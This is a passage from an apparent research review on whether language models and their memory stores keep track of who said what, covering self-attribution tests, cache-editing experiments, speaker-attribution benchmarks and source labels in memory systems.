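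| All runs | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

Without feedback, the models attributed about 62% of their own words to the user. Ranjan and colleagues relate the better scores on words the user supplied to Johnson's theory, in which perceived items leave richer traces than imagined ones. A simpler explanation is that most models tended to answer "external", meaning that the word came from the user. One version of Gemma 3 got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs without feedback, as a model that always answered "external" would. The researchers also calculated d′, which measures how well a model tells two sources apart, separately from any preference for one answer. Without feedback, it was close to zero for most models.

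Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. These correspond to about 84% and 79% accuracy for a model with no preference for either answer.

Feedback evened out the two scores but did not change the average. Llama 3.3 improved slightly, but the smallest Gemma model began to swap the two answers, which made its d′ negative. Feedback also made the models more likely to miscopy supplied words. The models' confidence ratings did not help identify errors, because the average rating was almost identical for right and wrong answers.

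The conversation contained the information needed to answer. The model had written the second word in both kinds of trial, so it had to check whether the word also appeared in the user's message, which a simple text search could have done perfectly. The researchers kept the default context length in Ollama, the software that ran the models, so the earliest pairs may have dropped out of the window in longer runs. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Still, the results suggest that keeping the full conversation in the window doesn't guarantee that a model will correctly identify which parts it wrote.

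### Whether an answer came from the context or the weights

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how models determine what source to report when asked where an answer came from. They gave four models with 7 to 32 billion weights a one-sentence document and a question, such as what the capital of France is. If the document stated that the capital was Paris, the model answered "Paris" and reported that the answer came from the context. If the document was about snow on the hills, the model gave the same answer but reported that it came from its own knowledge.

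The model could be doing one of three things when it makes this report. It could reread the document, it could check the answer against what it knows, or it could use a trace left in its key-value cache while it was answering. To find out which, Afendulev and colleagues edited the cache after the model had answered and before they asked about the source:

1. They deleted the document's keys and values, or replaced them with those of a different document. The report never changed in any of the four models, even though the models could quote the replacement document.
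2. They took two conversations with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cached keys and values for the question and answer from one to the other. The report changed every time to match the conversation they had copied from.

This is strong evidence for the trace. Rereading the document would have changed the report in the first test, and checking the answer against the model's knowledge would not have changed it in the second, because the answer was still "Paris".

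The trace of the source lies largely along particular directions in the keys and values, much like the time signal that Llama uses to order passages. In the two smaller models, pushing the values along such a direction reversed almost every report, while random pushes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. When the document and the model's knowledge disagreed, pushing the values while the model was still answering changed which source the answer came from in 51% to 85% of cases, although the instructions favoured the other source.

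These experiments don't show how often a model reports its source correctly. The researchers used only runs in which the model had already given the expected answer and report, so the perfect scores measure only the effect of the edits. The experiments also don't show whether the trace records that the model *used* the document or only that a relevant document was present. For example, a model that reads that Paris is the capital of France already knew this and could answer without using the document.

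The copying experiment has a consequence for external stores, though Afendulev and colleagues did not test any. The two conversations had the same question and answer, and only the cached numbers differed. A store that saves "the capital of France is Paris" as text therefore loses the trace, because a model that later reads the note will compute new keys and values from the note alone. Saving the cache itself, as Kfir and Kfir propose, would keep the trace. Saving the document along with the answer would also work, since the model could then recompute the trace.

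Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, look for reliance on weights without asking the model. They are concerned with retrieval systems that supply a document the model already saw in training. The model may then answer from its weights while appearing to use the document. Their method runs the model twice, with and without the document, and compares its internal vectors at the last token:

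$$s_\ell=(h_\ell^{\text{with}}-h_\ell^{\text{without}})\cdot v_\ell$$

Here *h* is the vector in layer ℓ, and *v* is the direction along which the differences between the two runs vary most. This gives one number per layer, and a simple classifier uses the numbers from 10 to 23 layers to predict whether the document was in the training data.

Yu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen training document above a randomly chosen new one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Across nine models, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best methods that use only the probability of the text.

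However, the classifier detects whether a document was in the model's training data, not whether the model answered from its weights. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't certify the source of any single answer. The training documents also came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the unseen ones from after February 2018, so the classifier might partly detect the age or subject of a passage. Comparing only documents on similar topics lowered the AUC by at most 0.06, which makes subject an unlikely explanation. But on another benchmark, MIMIR, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how MIMIR divides its documents, but the classifier could still be partly detecting age.

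Neither a model's own report nor its internal vectors can yet reliably show whether a given answer came from the context or the weights. This matters most for designs that write conversations into weights. CLAM, for example, stores a user's history in both an adapter and a text buffer, and its tests did not examine whether the model could identify which one an answer came from.

### Few tests ask stores about sources

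These studies tested context windows and weights, but very few tests measure source memory in an external store. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, recommend scoring separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is attributed to the right passage, but the usual memory benchmarks report only correctness. The conversations in these benchmarks also give a model little opportunity to confuse speakers. *GroupMemBench* (2026) classifies LoCoMo, LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench as lacking dialogues with multiple users.

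The clearest test of who said what comes from Owolabi (2026), in *SocialMemBench*. It has 43 invented groups of friends, relatives and neighbours, with 4 to 30 members each, whose members chat in the style of WhatsApp. One question asks who expressed the view that a photography session is worth more for its intention than for its number of shots. Keyword search can't answer this, because the speaker never put it in those words. GPT-4o-mini answered all the questions, so only the memory differed:

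| What the model received | Score on who said what |
|---|---|
| Original messages, found by similarity | 0.82 |
| Facts filed under the person they describe (Subject-Mem) | 0.78 |
| The whole conversation | 0.75 |
| Graphiti | 0.46 |
| LangMem | 0.39 |
| Mem0 | 0.31 |
| Cognee | 0.25 |

The last four are open-source memory systems that use a language model to extract facts from the conversation. Owolabi concludes that they lose the speaker's identity when they write records. The same model identified speakers well when given the original messages, which supports this conclusion. Using a stronger answering model or retrieving more records didn't close the gap in overall scores. Owolabi ran the systems with shared settings instead of their own defaults, which may have put them at a disadvantage, but the gap is very large.

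Subject-Mem, Owolabi's own experimental design, shows that extraction can keep track of who spoke. It also highlights the difference between the person who makes a statement and the person it is about, which matters in groups. *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stores these in separate fields. If Alice believes that Bob has agreed to something, the source is Alice and the "owner" is Bob. The system also keeps every original message with its sender.

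SpeakerMem-R1 beat other memory stores on most group-chat tests, but had little or no advantage over simpler methods. With one answering model, it scored 69.2% overall on SocialMemBench, against 69.4% when the model was given the entire conversation. With another model, it scored 64.4% against 71.3%. On GroupMemBench, keyword search beat it with the second model, by 46.2% to 42.7%. These scores cover every kind of question, so they don't measure how well it remembers sources in particular.

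Two other benchmarks resemble the office problem. *MemArena* (2026) includes questions that test order and source together, such as who first told an agent about an appointment and when. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) gives a model several streams of personal data that can contradict one another. No published test seems to test the same store on all three source questions.

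### How a guess becomes something a user said

A source label helps only if the software that writes the memory assigns it, the search returns it, and the answering model uses it. The guess about room 45 could lose its source at any of these points.

**Writing.** When an assistant tells a colleague in a chat that the meeting is probably in room 45, the chat software can record the sender's name without a model's help. But if a language model turns the message into a note such as "The meeting is in room 45", both the sender and the "probably" are lost. *DyadMem* (2026) has an explicit rule that something the user suspects must never be written as an objective fact. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same error, in which an assistant wrongly recalled that a user's friend was called Mark, the user replied that it was Joseph, and the memory system stored Mark.

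Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations, with the same claim in both conversations of a pair. The user states the claim in one conversation, while in the other it comes from a source that shouldn't settle the matter, such as an assistant's suggestion that the user never accepted. They then had seven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from real memory systems.

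In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models stored at least some of these claims as if they came from a better source than they did. In the remaining combination, they stored none of the claims. On average, the models left out 74% of the claims, stored 18% with too much authority and stored 8% with the source intact. About two-thirds of the stored claims therefore lost their source.

When Zhan and colleagues required models to store a claim, 67% of the stored claims had too much authority. The figure fell to 12% when they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and whether the user had agreed.

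Another remedy is to require evidence for every note. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemIR, a store in which each claim must point to a verbatim passage of the conversation. MemIR did better than other stores on general memory questions, but the paper does not score it separately on sources. The rule alone would not stop the guess, because the conversation contains a passage that names room 45, so the system would also have to check who wrote that passage. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends storing each record with its author, type of source, time, evidence and how the text was changed.

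**Searching.** Suppose the writer labels room 45 as the assistant's guess. If the label is in a separate field, the software must copy it into the context window with the text. A system with several kinds of record can also return the wrong one, such as one of REMem's facts without the gist that names the speaker. To answer a question about what Ben said, the system must filter its search by speaker. SpeakerMem-R1 does this by turning the question into conditions on the source and owner before it searches.

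Even a source label that reaches the context window may have little effect on what the model does. In a second test, Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a stored claim and a task that depended on it, such as updating a user's details. They counted how often the models acted on the claim when its source justified doing so and when it did not.

| What the stored record contained | Acted without justification | Acted with justification |
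|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Describing the source in words made surprisingly little difference, so a model given the note "the assistant guessed room 45" might still send everyone there. A separate label worked much better, but it indicated what the model could use each memory for, not only who had spoken, and the researchers supplied the correct label in every case.

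They also tested a complete system in which a model identified the message behind each memory and the software assigned the label from the sender's role. Unjustified actions fell from 59 to 0 out of 350, while justified ones stayed about the same (139 and 140). This suggests that labels can work without human help, at least on conversations built for the purpose. The labels can't restore claims that the writer left out.

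In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), answers produced with the memory system Mem0 were correct 70% of the time when the search returned only the correct evidence. Accuracy fell to 36% when the search also returned a memory that contradicted the evidence.

If the sender label is lost at any stage, then on Friday the assistant has three notes, dated 2, 4 and 5 March, with no record of who sent them. A rule that prefers the latest note picks room 45. When Ana asks where the meeting is, the assistant may wrongly tell her that she said on Thursday it was in room 45. The models in the word-pair test made the same kind of mistake when they attributed most of their own words to the user.

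The problem becomes harder to undo if Ana answers, "Thanks, room 45 then." Because a user has now named the room, a perfectly accurate writer will store it with Ana's name, and every later check of the label will pass. Zhan and colleagues sensibly propose that the label should follow the message that established a claim, not whoever repeated it last. Applying this rule would require the store to keep a link from Ana's reply on Friday back to the guess on Thursday. Even then, Ana might have heard about the room from someone else, which the conversation alone wouldn't show.
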